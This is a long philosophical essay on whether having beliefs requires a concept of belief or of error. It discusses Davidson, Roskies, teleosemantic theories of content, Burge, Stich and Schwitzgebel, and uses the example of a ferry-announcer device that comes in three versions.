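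Davidson thinks the concept of belief serves to explain the gap between what speakers hold true and what is true. He infers that we get the concept only from its role in interpreting language. The example shows that interpreters need the concept, but other people may need it too. A hunter who sees his companion creeping up on a log may realise that the man has taken it for a boar, although neither has spoken. Davidson would have to say that the hunter couldn't have had this thought without having learned to understand speech.

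Davidson gives another reason, which he calls triangulation. When a child sees a ferry, light crosses the water, enters her eyes and sets off activity in her brain. It isn't obvious why her thought should be about the ferry and not about the light or what is happening at the back of her eye. More sensations won't settle this. Davidson compares the senses to messengers. If we doubt the first ones, there is no point in questioning more who may be equally untrustworthy.

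Suppose her father is now standing beside her on the quay. The light reaches him by a different path, but both chains of causes begin at the ferry, where their lines of sight meet. When she says "ferry" and he smiles, each is responding to both the ferry and the other person. If she calls a barge a "ferry" and he says "No, barge", they have reacted differently to the same thing, which makes possible the idea that one of them is wrong.

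*Rational Animals* compares this to judging distance. A man bolted to the ground could tell which direction a tower was in, but often not how far away it was. If he could move, he could sight the tower from a second place and work out the distance using the line between the two places. Language provides such a base line between two people. Davidson admits that this is only an analogy, and that he doesn't know how to show there is no other way to acquire the concept of objective truth.

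Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that nothing in the triangle requires speech. The father and daughter could look for a lost shoe together and discover, from where each of them looks, that they had expected it to be in different places. She also thinks the account is circular, because the child must already see her father as part of the world outside her mind before he can provide a second point of view on it. This would be a serious problem if the child deliberately triangulated, as a surveyor does. But on Davidson's account, people react to one another and to things around them before they have any thoughts, so the child needn't begin by recognising her father as anything. Davidson would find it harder to explain why shared action couldn't do what he thinks only language can.

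### Correct answers in Turing's test

If Davidson's argument succeeds, belief requires language, but it doesn't follow that anything that produces correct sentences has beliefs. Davidson rejects that further claim in *Turing's Test* (1990), where he says that a machine's words may get their meaning entirely from its programmer. He alters Turing's test in stages to find out whether the machine itself means anything by them.

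In the original test, an interrogator has to say which of two terminals is connected to a human being. Davidson remarks that even a pebble that gave no response would get a score, and perhaps not a bad one, since some interrogators might take it for a very surly person. He therefore drops the comparison and lets the interrogator question a single object. If the object produces faultless English and its answers suit the questions, this is good evidence that thought is responsible for the answers, but someone else may have done all the thinking before the test began.

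Davidson next brings the object into the open, where the interrogator can watch it respond to things that both of them perceive. If it calls dogs "dogs" and chairs "chairs", and its answers change as the dogs come and go, the interrogator can start to connect its words with the world. Davidson doesn't object to Turing's test relying on outward behaviour, as its critics often do, but he thinks it lets the interrogator see too little of what can be observed from outside.

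Even watching the object may not be enough, unless we watch long enough to learn something of its past. Davidson borrows an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a man has never come across a dog but has often met cogs, animals that look exactly like dogs. When he sees a dog, he says "That's a dog", but he is wrong, because by "dog" he means a cog. Davidson's rigged computer has met neither animal, so it means neither by the word.

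A companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, goes further with a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson holds that it has no thoughts, because it has never had any contact with the things it seems to be talking about. He doesn't object to its accidental origin, and he wouldn't mind if a friend turned out to be made of silicon. He sees no reason why an artefact with the right abilities and history couldn't think.

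The copy is awkward for his theory, though. If it reaches into its pocket for a coin and finds none, it will frown, try the other pocket and say that it was wrong. We would normally call someone who did this surprised. Davidson says that anyone who grasps the concept of truth can think. Since he denies that the copy can think, he has to say that it lacks this concept on its first morning, although nothing it does would show this. An announcer that talked exactly like version 3 would also lack the concept if its parts had come together by chance overnight.

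Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on turing*, accepts that some concepts depend on a causal connection with their object. He argues that a machine without such connections could not grasp certain propositions, but that this wouldn't rule out all thought. He leaves open whether Turing's machine can think. Arithmetic seems a good example for him, because nobody has causal contact with the number seven as they do with dogs. Davidson could reply that we learn the number words by counting things we can see, but he would have to show that there is no other way to learn them. If there is another way, the announcer's lack of contact with ferries doesn't explain why it couldn't believe that nine is less than ten.

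Davidson's requirements also bear on Williams's machine, which can't be insincere. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson considers people who use sentences only to make honest assertions. He thinks they could have a language if they were able to use the same sentences for other purposes, but he finds such people unimaginable, because anyone who knows when others would count her sentences as true would almost certainly notice that she could use them to lie, tease or tell stories. If Davidson is right, a speaker who understands truth well enough to have beliefs will soon discover how to misstate them, and so will also pass Williams's test.

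### Three readings of "concept of belief"

In *Davidson’s Master Argument*, the central part of her paper, Roskies reduces the disputed premises to two claims:

- Whatever has beliefs has a concept of belief.
- Whatever has a concept of belief has a language.

The argument works only if "concept of belief" means the same in both claims. Roskies tries three meanings.

On the most demanding account, having the concept of belief requires the ability to recognise other people's false beliefs. Psychologists test this with false-belief tasks. Typically, a child watches a puppet put a sweet in a box and leave the room, and someone then moves the sweet to a drawer. When the puppet comes back, the child has to say where it will look. Until they are about four, most children say it will look in the drawer, where the sweet is. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under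 the bed", and Roskies finds it hard to deny that they believe what they say. If they do, they have beliefs without the concept of belief, and the first claim, that having beliefs requires that concept, is false.

Some psychologists think the usual task underestimates young children, because it also requires them to follow a story and hold back the obvious answer. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), whom Roskies cites, devised a version without words. Their results suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they develop language. If they do, the second claim is false. Roskies concludes that the demanding reading fails whichever group of psychologists is right.

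The least demanding meaning requires only an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. This meaning is closest to Davidson's remarks about surprise and objective truth, and it is much more plausible that every believer has this understanding. But Roskies argues that infants have it without language, which would make the second claim false again.

On the intermediate reading, the creature must be able to attribute mental states with content to itself and others. If attributing any such state is enough, Roskies thinks that research on monkeys and apes already counts against the second claim. If the creature must attribute beliefs, the second claim may be true, since there is no compelling evidence that animals without language can do this. But then the first claim needs a defence. *Davidson's Master Argument* grants that thinking of oneself as a believer may be necessary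 for some sophisticated kinds of reasoning, but finds no clear argument that it is necessary for having beliefs. If anything, it seems that one must have beliefs before one can have beliefs about them.

Davidson would answer this last point by denying that either beliefs or the concept of belief comes first. He thinks they arrive together and by degrees, and sees little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. This is reasonable for a two-year-old, but it doesn't show why the two must arrive together. According to Roskies, both claims are true only if "concept of belief" means something different in each, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Ulrike Pompe-Alama agrees in her commentary, *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, that Davidson's strategy fails.

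### Infants and the missing toy

Roskies's case against the least demanding reading rests largely on experiments that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Infants, some only five months old, saw one toy go behind a screen, and then a second. When the screen came down, there were either two toys or only one, and the infants looked longer when there was only one. Wynn also ran trials with other small numbers, up to three, and trials in which a toy was taken away. The subtraction trials matter because infants might simply prefer looking at a single toy. After one of two toys was taken away, the infants should have expected to see one, and they looked longer when there were two. Roskies takes the longer looks as a sign of surprise, in infants more than a year away from developing language.

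Davidson could reply that the experiment shows only a failed expectation. Something in the infant was prepared for two toys, and the mismatch keeps the infant looking. Any system that learns from what it sees would benefit from looking longer at what it failed to predict. The port could give version 2 of the announcer a camera that stays on the berth for an extra minute whenever the sensor and the table disagree. Like the infant, it would look longer when an expectation failed, but we wouldn't conclude that the announcer had noticed its own mistake. To notice a mistake of its own, the infant would have to remember what it took to be behind the screen and regard that as having been wrong, and we can't tell from how long it looks whether it does.

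This reply seems right about looking times, but Davidson can't use it against everything an infant might do. If she crawled behind the stage to search for the other toy and, after a few such tricks, started checking behind the screen before it came down, her behaviour would look much more like Arthur's. A critic might still explain it as a set of habits. But if Davidson accepted such an explanation for every creature that can't speak, however strained it was, he would be assuming from the start that only speakers can be surprised, rather than using surprise as a test.

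Some of the findings are less secure than others. Roskies mentions unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey that casts doubt on how to interpret some of them, and concedes that Onishi and Baillargeon's infants may have attributed something simpler than beliefs. Other laboratories have since had trouble reproducing the results of nonverbal false-belief tasks, and attempts to repeat Wynn's experiments have had mixed success. The problems with the false-belief tasks do little to weaken Roskies's case against the demanding reading. If infants don't understand false beliefs, talkative two-year-olds probably don't either, and they still have beliefs without the concept. Her case against the least demanding reading is more vulnerable, because it depends on there being at least one creature that has no language but understands that it can be wrong.

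### From "can be false" to "knows that it can be false"

The first of Roskies's two claims needs support even if every infant study fails. Davidson sometimes moves very quickly from the fact that beliefs can be false to the conclusion that believers must know this. He writes that it is always possible to classify something wrongly, and takes this to show that classifying something requires the concept of truth. A little later he says that only someone who knows that error is possible can be right or wrong about anything. But the fact that beliefs can be false does not show that believers must know this, just as the fact that a fever is dangerous does not show that the patient knows fevers can be dangerous.

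However, people can do some things only if they understand what they are doing. Davidson thinks that computers play chess only metaphorically, because a player has to know what winning is, which requires some idea of what rules and games are. Similarly, a toddler who knocks over his king hasn't resigned, because he doesn't know what resigning is. If having a belief is like playing chess, Davidson is right that believers must understand how beliefs can be wrong. The comparison fits a woman defending her opinion in an argument, since she has to know what would count against it. It fits less well when a man ducks under a branch while thinking about his supper. If asked, he could consider whether he was wrong about the branch, but it isn't clear why his belief that it was there should depend on that ability.

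Davidson's best answer returns to the earthworm. For the worm to be wrong about the poison, something must make it true that it classified the poison as food, and not just as something with a certain taste, which would have been correct. A person can settle how she classified a toadstool by recognising afterwards that she took it for a mushroom. If nothing else could settle this, a creature with no idea of error would have no beliefs that could be false, and so no beliefs. But if the purpose for which a response evolved, or the way an animal learned it, can also fix what the animal's states are about, then the worm may be wrong about the poison without having any idea that it could be.

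## Being wrong without the idea of being wrong

A frog will snap at a lead pellet flicked past it and swallow it. This looks like a mistake, though frogs presumably never think about mistakes. To show that it is one, we need some fact about the frog, its past or its ancestors that makes a state in its brain stand for food, rather than for whatever triggers the state. The state would then misrepresent when a pellet triggered it, meaning that its truth conditions weren't met.

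Belief requires at least the possibility of error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that aren't sunny. A theory of what makes a state about sunshine must therefore allow the state to occur when it isn't sunny.

### Why the simplest theory leaves no room for error

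On the simplest theory, brain states carry information in the same way that smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 definition. A state carries the information that something is so if and only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. No state can therefore carry false information, so if states simply meant whatever they carried information about, none could misrepresent anything.

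A state F makes the frog snap. If flies cause F 98 times in a hundred and pellets cause it the other two, the probability that there is a fly, given F, is 0.98, so F doesn't carry the information that there is a fly. F does carry the information that there is a fly or a pellet, because the probability of that is 1.

Some theorists use a looser definition, which requires only that a state raise the probability of what it is about. This definition gives us no reason to say that F is about flies and not about pellets. Suppose that a fly is within the frog's reach 1% of the time and a pellet 0.01% of the time. F then raises the probability of a fly by a factor of 98 and that of a pellet by a factor of 200.

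The same trouble arises if we speak of causes instead of probabilities. *Covariance II*, a chapter on the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, describes what he called the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol stands for the property whose instances reliably cause it. Applied to the frog, the theory leads to an odd result:

1. F means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Flies reliably cause F, and so do pellets of the right size and speed.
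3. So F means "fly or pellet".
4. Whenever a pellet causes F, there is a fly or a pellet in front of the frog, so F is true.

Fodor called this the disjunction problem. We can turn any apparent error into a truth by adding its cause to the meaning with an "or". For example, the visitor could have made the sailor right by defining "brok" in her own dictionary as "ferry, or barge in fog".

Ruling out mistaken causes alone wouldn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, yet the thought isn't about questions, and nobody has a false belief. So the theory needs a way to tell which of a state's many causes determine what it means.

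### What a state is supposed to indicate

Dretske's first answer was that an inner state gets its meaning during learning. Suppose a child learns the word "robin" from parents who show her only robins. Her inner state comes to mean whatever it carried information about by the end of the lessons, so if she later applies the word to a chaffinch, she is wrong. Fodor objected that a chaffinch would have set off the same state if one had flown by during the lessons. If so, the state never carried the information that there was a robin, only that there was a robin or something much like one.

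Dretske later relied on functions to explain misrepresentation. A doorbell with a short circuit rings when nobody is there, and we still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because that is what the bell is for. We gave the bell its function, but Dretske thought that biological needs could supply functions that nobody had assigned (Feser, 2010). On this view, a state whose function is to indicate that it is dark has "it is dark" as its content (*Dretske on naturalizing the mind*). The state misrepresents if it occurs in daylight.

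His example was a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets called magnetosomes. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held over the tank can make them swim up and die. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they are misrepresenting where it is. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly, and the bacteria die only because the field no longer leads to safe water. The bacteria's need for water with little oxygen doesn't seem to settle which function the magnetosomes have.

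Dretske concluded that bacteria are too simple to provide a clear case of misrepresentation. He wanted an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. A bird may recognise a foul-tasting butterfly by its wings, then by its smell, and next summer by the way it flies. Because the list of signs isn't fixed, the best candidate for what the bird's state is about is the butterfly itself. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this appeal to learning still doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible. A critic can say that the state means "any of the signs the bird has learned so far", and that its meaning changes whenever the bird learns a new sign. This is a strained way to describe a bird, but Dretske's account of indication doesn't clearly rule it out.

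### What the user of a state needs

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan looked at what an animal does with a state instead of what causes it. She distinguished the producer of a sign from its consumer, which is whatever responds to it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. A call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. Running into a tree helps if there is a leopard, so the first call means that a leopard is there, whatever prompted the caller.

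In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue and swallows what it catches. This machinery helped the frog's ancestors only when it caught food. F therefore means that there is food, and it misrepresents when there is only a pellet. It would still misrepresent if pellets came to outnumber flies. Similarly, a nervous beaver may slap its tail on the water many times for every real danger, but the slap still means danger, because diving for cover has benefited beavers only when there was danger. DeLancey's lecture notes on Millikan, *PHL471*, apply the theory to the bacteria too. Their magnets represent the direction away from oxygen, not north, because going north does not in itself benefit a bacterium.

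Millikan stresses that an item's proper function depends on its history, not its present powers, so a malformed eye can have the function of seeing although it can't see. This dependence on history also invites an objection that, according to Artiga (2012), was originally aimed at theories like hers. If lightning produced an exact copy of the frog in a swamp, the copy would have no ancestors, so nothing in it would have a function. It would snap at the same pellets as an ordinary frog but never be mistaken. Davidson accepted a similar conclusion about the swamp copy of himself. Millikan can accept it too, since swamp copies don't occur, but it will seem strange to anyone who thinks a creature's errors depend on how it is now.

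### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to explain error without relying on history. He published his account in 1987 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, refined it in 1990. In his account, errors depend on correct uses, not the other way round. In an example from the study notes *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), both mice and shrews cause a person to think "mouse". If mice didn't cause the thought, shrews wouldn't either, because a shrew causes it only by being taken for a mouse. But if the person learned to tell shrews from mice, mice would still cause it. So the thought means "mouse", and it misrepresents whenever a shrew causes it.

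The result for the frog is different. Given the frog's eyes, pellets would stop causing F only if the frog stopped responding to small, dark, moving things, and then flies wouldn't cause F either. Each connection therefore depends on the other. Fodor accepted that F then means something like "small dark thing moving". On his view, a frog that swallows a pellet has represented its surroundings correctly, though it hasn't caught any food. On this point he is surprisingly close to Davidson's view of the hummingbird and the plastic flower.

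A common objection to Fodor's account is that its crucial "if" is unclear. If mice stopped causing the thought because the person had gone blind, shrews would stop causing it too. But if mice stopped causing it because they had come to look like hedgehogs, shrews would go on causing it. Fodor needs to count the first case and exclude the second, and it is hard to say why without assuming that the thought is about mice.

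In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) raises a difficulty for the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Fodor. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, and our colour experiences are always wrong in the same way. The three theories have trouble allowing for this because they explain what a state means by what it corresponds to when all goes well, so on their accounts an error has to be a departure from some successful cases.

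*Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, reports that some philosophers at Rutgers, where Fodor taught, consider it accepted wisdom that nobody properly solved the disjunction problem. The post itself takes the milder view that the theories made important progress, and that may be enough to answer whether error requires a concept of error. Evolution may not settle whether F means "fly", "food" or "something nourishing and small", but a pellet is none of these. If F has any of these meanings, the frog is wrong about the pellet, even though it has no opinion about whether it is wrong.

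### Burge's charge against Davidson

The American philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that Davidson and many others expected far too much of creatures that merely perceive. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he attacks a view he calls Individual Representationalism. By his definition, quoted in *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, the view holds that to represent the world objectively, an individual must also represent the conditions that make this possible. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book explains that Davidson's demand for a concept of objectivity is one version of this view. Burge calls such demands "hyper-intellectualizing".

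Burge argues from the science of vision. The same pattern of light on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away, or from a grey wall in sunlight or a white one in shade. The visual system has to settle on one possibility, and it usually gets it right. A white wall still looks white in shadow, and a plate looks round when seen from the side. Burge calls these abilities perceptual constancies and thinks they distinguish perceiving a thing from merely reacting to stimulation. Psychologists can state the principles by which the visual system works, but the system conforms to them without representing them.

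The visual system can also go wrong. In an Ames room, which has a slanting back wall but looks rectangular through a peephole, a person who walks from one corner to the other seems to grow because the viewer's visual system treats the room as an ordinary one. This perception is inaccurate, and it would be just as inaccurate if the viewer were a baby. In *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*, Coliva (2012) writes that Burge thinks Davidson was wrong to recognise only bare sensory discrimination and fully propositional thought, because perception is neither.

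Burge disagrees with Dretske and Millikan, though, who hold that a state is in error when something fails to do its biological job. He thinks error and biological failure are different. An animal that sees predators where there are none might survive better for its inaccurate perceptions, because all the running makes it stronger and more agile. In *Entitlement*, Burge argues that any belief or perception could be useful but wrong, or right but harmful. Since it still fails in some respect whenever it is wrong, he concludes that it must have a function that is neither biological nor practical. He calls this a representational function, and says that a belief's representational function is to be true. This is a good reason not to equate truth with usefulness, but Millikan doesn't quite do that. She uses past benefits to settle what a state is about, and the state is then true or false whatever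 good it does today. Burge also doesn't explain where representational functions come from in a way that would persuade someone who doubted there were any.

How far this counts against Davidson depends on whether it applies to beliefs as well as perceptions. According to the Notre Dame review, Burge's criticism is devastating as a whole, but he sometimes reads his opponents uncharitably, for instance when he writes as if Davidson's triangle required a conversation. Davidson might also grant that a baby's visual system can get a room's shape wrong but deny that the baby believes anything about the room. Burge himself distinguishes perception from belief. Coliva explains that on his view a perception is more like a sketch drawn from a particular viewpoint than like a sentence. It contains nothing that corresponds to "not" or "if", and it can't separate a plate's roundness from the plate.

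Schwarz objects that Burge's account leaves a gap. A spider on its way to its prey often loses sight of it, yet seems to keep track of where it is. The spider can't be perceiving the prey while it is out of sight, and on Burge's account perception is the only way a spider can represent anything. If there are states that last when the object is out of view and guide what the animal does next, they are already closer to beliefs than a sketch is.

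Burge does apply his point to belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that he thinks children are entitled to rely on beliefs they form from what they see, although they couldn't understand what entitles them. He adds that some animals probably have reasons for such beliefs. On this view, a two-year-old who sees the cat on the wall and believes that it is there would need concepts of cats and walls, but not of truth. Davidson would reply that she doesn't have the concept of a cat until she can recognise when one has been misclassified. Burge's work on vision weakens this reply, because it describes a kind of error that can occur without anyone recognising it. But that work doesn't explain what must be added to an accurate or inaccurate state to make it a belief.

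### States that represent but aren't beliefs

Representing something isn't enough for believing it, because people's heads contain many states that represent things they don't believe. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls these subdoxastic states. They help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves.

One of his examples comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to be in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the viewers must have registered the size of the shift, but they couldn't report it and had no idea why the patch looked closer or farther away. In another experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, identical except that he had enlarged the pupils in one. The men found that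 one more attractive but generally couldn't say what the difference was.

Stich thinks we refuse to call these states beliefs for two reasons. The first is that we usually have access to our beliefs. Someone who believes the ferry has left will say so if asked, provided she is attentive, cooperative and so on. She doesn't have to think about belief to do this. Stich notes that toddlers can agree that something is so before they can answer "Do you believe that?"

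The second reason is that beliefs combine freely. Stich calls them "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief, given suitable others, can help lead to almost any other. Suppose that a speaker's brain stores a certain rule of English grammar, and that she comes to believe that if this is a rule of English, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule only helps her understand sentences and judge whether they are grammatical. If a linguist convinced her that the rule was correct, she would draw the conclusion at once. The stored state and the new belief represent the same rule, but only the belief is available to her whatever she is thinking about.

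Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. Since he thought that only beliefs take part in inference, he counted the stimulations as beliefs. Stich accepts that there may be inference at this level but rejects the principle that it involves only beliefs. He points out that Harman had trouble saying what a person believes when her retina is stimulated in a certain way. The belief couldn't be that her retina was being stimulated, since she might never have heard of retinas, so Harman suggested that words might be unable to express it.

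Stich's requirement can't be that people draw every conclusion they could. A man may know that the bakery closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, and still walk there for bread. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people put into words are less well integrated than philosophers suppose, that the states behind their wordless behaviour are better integrated than philosophers suppose, and that neither kind fully meets the standard. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later discussion of Stich's distinction, imagines someone who consciously judges that a rule of grammar holds, and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but isn't disposed to infer that he is mistaken. This person might believe the rule and reason badly, but if she could never use the rule in any reasoning, it would be much less clear what her judgement amounted to.

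Hurley's *Making sense of animals* raises a further doubt. It argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without being able to carry them from one setting to another. The animal must be able to pursue the same end by different means, and to try, fail and try again. A rat that has learned by simple conditioning to approach the place where food arrives doesn't meet this standard, because it keeps approaching even when doing so makes the food stay away. An animal that changed its method would meet it, and its mistakes would matter to what it does. Hurley describes such an animal as occupying an "island of rationality". Her argument is about reasons for action, so Stich could accept it and still not call the animal's states beliefs. It seems better to say that free combination comes in degrees, and that a state that serves one fixed purpose has almost none.

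### Whose functions does the announcer have?

On the May morning, version 1's entry for the Holm ferry was supposed to give the departure time and didn't. If functions that come from designers count, the entry misrepresented the departure time. Millikan allows that a device can derive functions from whatever produced it, and such functions are real. An artificial heart is for pumping blood even though engineers gave it that function.

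But the announcer's functions are easier to change than a frog's. Suppose the port sells version 2 to an aquarium, which mounts the sensor beside a pool and uses the table to record when a seal dives in. The entry "9:25" is now about a seal, though nothing inside the device has changed. A zookeeper who used the frog to count pellets wouldn't change what its snapping is for, since a frog that caught only pellets would starve. In versions 1 and 2, the entries' consumers are mainly passengers, who benefit from running to the quay only if a ferry is about to leave. The entries get their content from what passengers do with the announcements, so the error is still an error for observers, as it was on Davidson's account of his robot.

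At 9:10 a gull trips version 2's sensor, and the theories disagree about the resulting entry much as they do about the pellet. The entry is false if it is supposed to record departures, or if its truth depends on what helps the passengers. On Fodor's account, ferries and gulls trip the sensor in the same way, so the entry means only that something has tripped it, and is true. Dretske would find a single sensor as inconclusive as a single magnet, and Burge would say that a switch has no constancies and so does not perceive. Version 3 is a better candidate on Dretske's account, because it can get evidence of a departure from the sensor, the timetable or the cars on the ramp, and can compare these sources.

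The difference is larger in inference. Version 1 can report the entries in its table to anyone who asks but can do almost nothing else with them, which makes them the reverse of Stich's examples. Suppose a teacher tells version 2 that her class will miss the museum tour if the Holm ferry leaves before 9:30. Its table lists the ferry at 9:25, but it has nowhere to store what she said, whereas version 3 can tell her to ring the museum. Engineers could give version 2 a rule about museums, and then another about tides, but each would link the entry to only one more kind of output. The spreadsheet with the wrong rent has the same limit, because it uses the figure only where somebody has written a formula for it.

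Version 3 also understands that it can be wrong, so it doesn't show whether free inference could occur without that understanding. A device without it might accept any statement from staff or passengers, combine it with whatever else it holds, and act on the results by booking buses and raising the gangway. When a new statement conflicted with an old one, the device would drop the old one and everything it had concluded from it, without ever considering that it had been wrong. Davidson would say that such a device takes nothing to be so. He could add that anything able to reason from "if the ferry leaves before 9:30" must be able to entertain a departure time without accepting it, which is a step towards understanding that what one accepts may be false. But it is only a step, because a small child can reason with an "if" without wondering whether she might be mistaken. She may know that the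 family will stay at home if it rains, see the rain and take off her boots.

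## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The child who takes off her boots when she sees the rain will also say that it's raining if her brother asks about the weather, and stare at him if he comes in from the garden dry. On a dispositional theory, believing that it is raining consists in having tendencies like these. Something in her brain produces them, but we can say what she believes without knowing what that something is.

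### Ryle's skater

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gives the example of a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. He is prone to say so, contradict people who deny it, and draw conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn others. Ryle says these things "hang together on a common propositional hook", because we have to mention thin ice to describe any of them properly.

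Ryle groups "know" with words for skills, because someone who knows something is equipped to get it right, and "believe" with words for habits, loyalties and fears. We ask how a man knows that the ice is thin, but why he believes it. A skater who believes the ice is thin can have the whole tendency and be wrong, since he will skate cautiously round the edge even if the ice is a foot thick.

Version 1 of the announcer, which gives correct times all winter, has something like a skill. Ryle says that a child can tell the time if his reports regularly match the clock, but not if he calls out times at random. Version 1 meets a similar standard until May. Whether it also believes that the ferry leaves at 9:40 depends on what else it tends to do.

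Ryle's list includes imagining a disaster, which isn't outward behaviour, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that philosophers usually take him for a behaviourist. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks items like this on the list deserve more attention.

### Acting, inferring and feeling

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, considers the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who has it tends to say so when asked and to offer a thirsty guest a beer, which are behavioural dispositions. She also tends to conclude that there is beer in the house, a cognitive disposition, and to feel surprise if she opens the fridge and finds none. Schwitzgebel calls this last tendency a phenomenal disposition, meaning a disposition to have a certain conscious experience. H. H. Price had already argued for including inference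 in the dispositional account in a Gifford lecture, *The Dispositional Analysis*. He pointed out that acting as if something were true covers only practical reasoning, while people draw conclusions of every kind from what they believe.

Schwitzgebel calls this cluster of dispositions a stereotype, like the stripes and four legs we associate with tigers. A three-legged tiger is still a tiger, and similarly, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter at the time. He compares this to being hot-tempered, which is also just a matter of how a person tends to act and feel.

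Some departures from the stereotype don't count against a belief. Joe may know there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel calls such departures excused. As a rough guide, an excused departure is confined to particular circumstances, so Joe would conform to the stereotype again once the guest had gone. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could turn this guide into a strict rule.

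What people do also depends on what they want, as it did for Williams's man on the bridge. Roderick Chisholm used cases like this against definitions of belief purely in terms of behaviour. Schwitzgebel can mention people's wants when he describes their dispositions, because he isn't attempting such a definition. He adds that the stereotypes express, in part, how we think people ought to reason. This partly answers Kripke's objection that dispositions only describe what people will do.

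### Between believing and not believing

Many philosophers think a belief is a representation in the mind, which suggests that a person either has it or doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks a dispositional theory handles mixed cases better. In one of his examples, Ellen, who learned Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man.

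Ellen confidently agrees with the rule in one situation and confidently departs from it in another, so it would be inaccurate to describe her as simply 60% sure of it. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to predict which side she would take in a debate, but that description would mislead us about the mistakes she will make when she speaks Spanish. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

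Another example is closer to the announcer's case. A girl studying for a test reads and remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. But she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives, so she won't conclude that Europeans landed there. If we were discussing how well she would do in a quiz on dates, we might say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. In other conversations we might hesitate to say so, although nothing about her has changed.

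### The profile of a belief about the ferry

The table below lists dispositions that go with believing that the Holm ferry leaves at 9:40. All three versions of the announcer initially have 9:40 in their timetables.

| Disposition | Kind | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "9:40" when someone asks | Behavioural | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Object when someone says "9:25" | Behavioural | No | No | Yes |
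| Get to the quay in time, or help others to | Behavioural | Only by announcing the time | Only by announcing the time | By advising passengers |
| Conclude that someone arriving at 9:45 will miss the ferry | Cognitive | No | Only with a rule for this | Yes |
| Stop saying "9:40" when the ferry leaves at 9:25 | Behavioural | No | Yes, if the sensor works | Yes |
| Withdraw what it said earlier | Behavioural | No | No | Yes |
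| Change plans that relied on 9:40, such as the bus on Holm | Cognitive | No | No | Yes |
| Feel surprise at finding the berth empty at 9:30 | Felt | No | No | Only if it can feel anything |

On most days, passengers hear only the behavior in the first row, giving the right time. On a winter morning with no delays, recordings of the three versions might be identical. The versions differ in what they would do if a passenger contradicted them or the ferry left early. Such dispositions may never show themselves. Ryle's example is a careful driver who is ready for a donkey to bolt out of a side street, although that possibility has never occurred to him.

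Sensitivity to error appears in the lower half of the table. A human passenger who finds the berth empty stops expecting the ferry, tells her friend that she gave him the wrong time, and rings her sister on Holm about the bus. Version 2 does only the equivalent of the first. We excuse Joe's silence about his beer because of special circumstances, but we can't excuse Version 2 in the same way, because it lacks most of the other dispositions in all circumstances.

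### Is a concept of error on the list?

Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions for the belief about beer includes surprise but not the thought "I was wrong". Davidson would say that nobody can be surprised without some such thought. Even if Davidson is right, surprise is only one item on the list, and Schwitzgebel holds that no item is necessary. So on Schwitzgebel's account, a creature without the concept of error could still believe something if it had enough of the other dispositions.

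For an adult, the concept still seems to belong on the list. We expect a grown passenger to be able to say "I think it's 9:40, but I may be wrong", to check when the answer matters, and to admit it afterwards if she was mistaken. If she couldn't make sense of the idea that she might be wrong, we would wonder how well she understood what she was saying. We expect none of this from a two-year-old who believes that her shoes are by the door. She looks for them there, and looks elsewhere if she doesn't find them.

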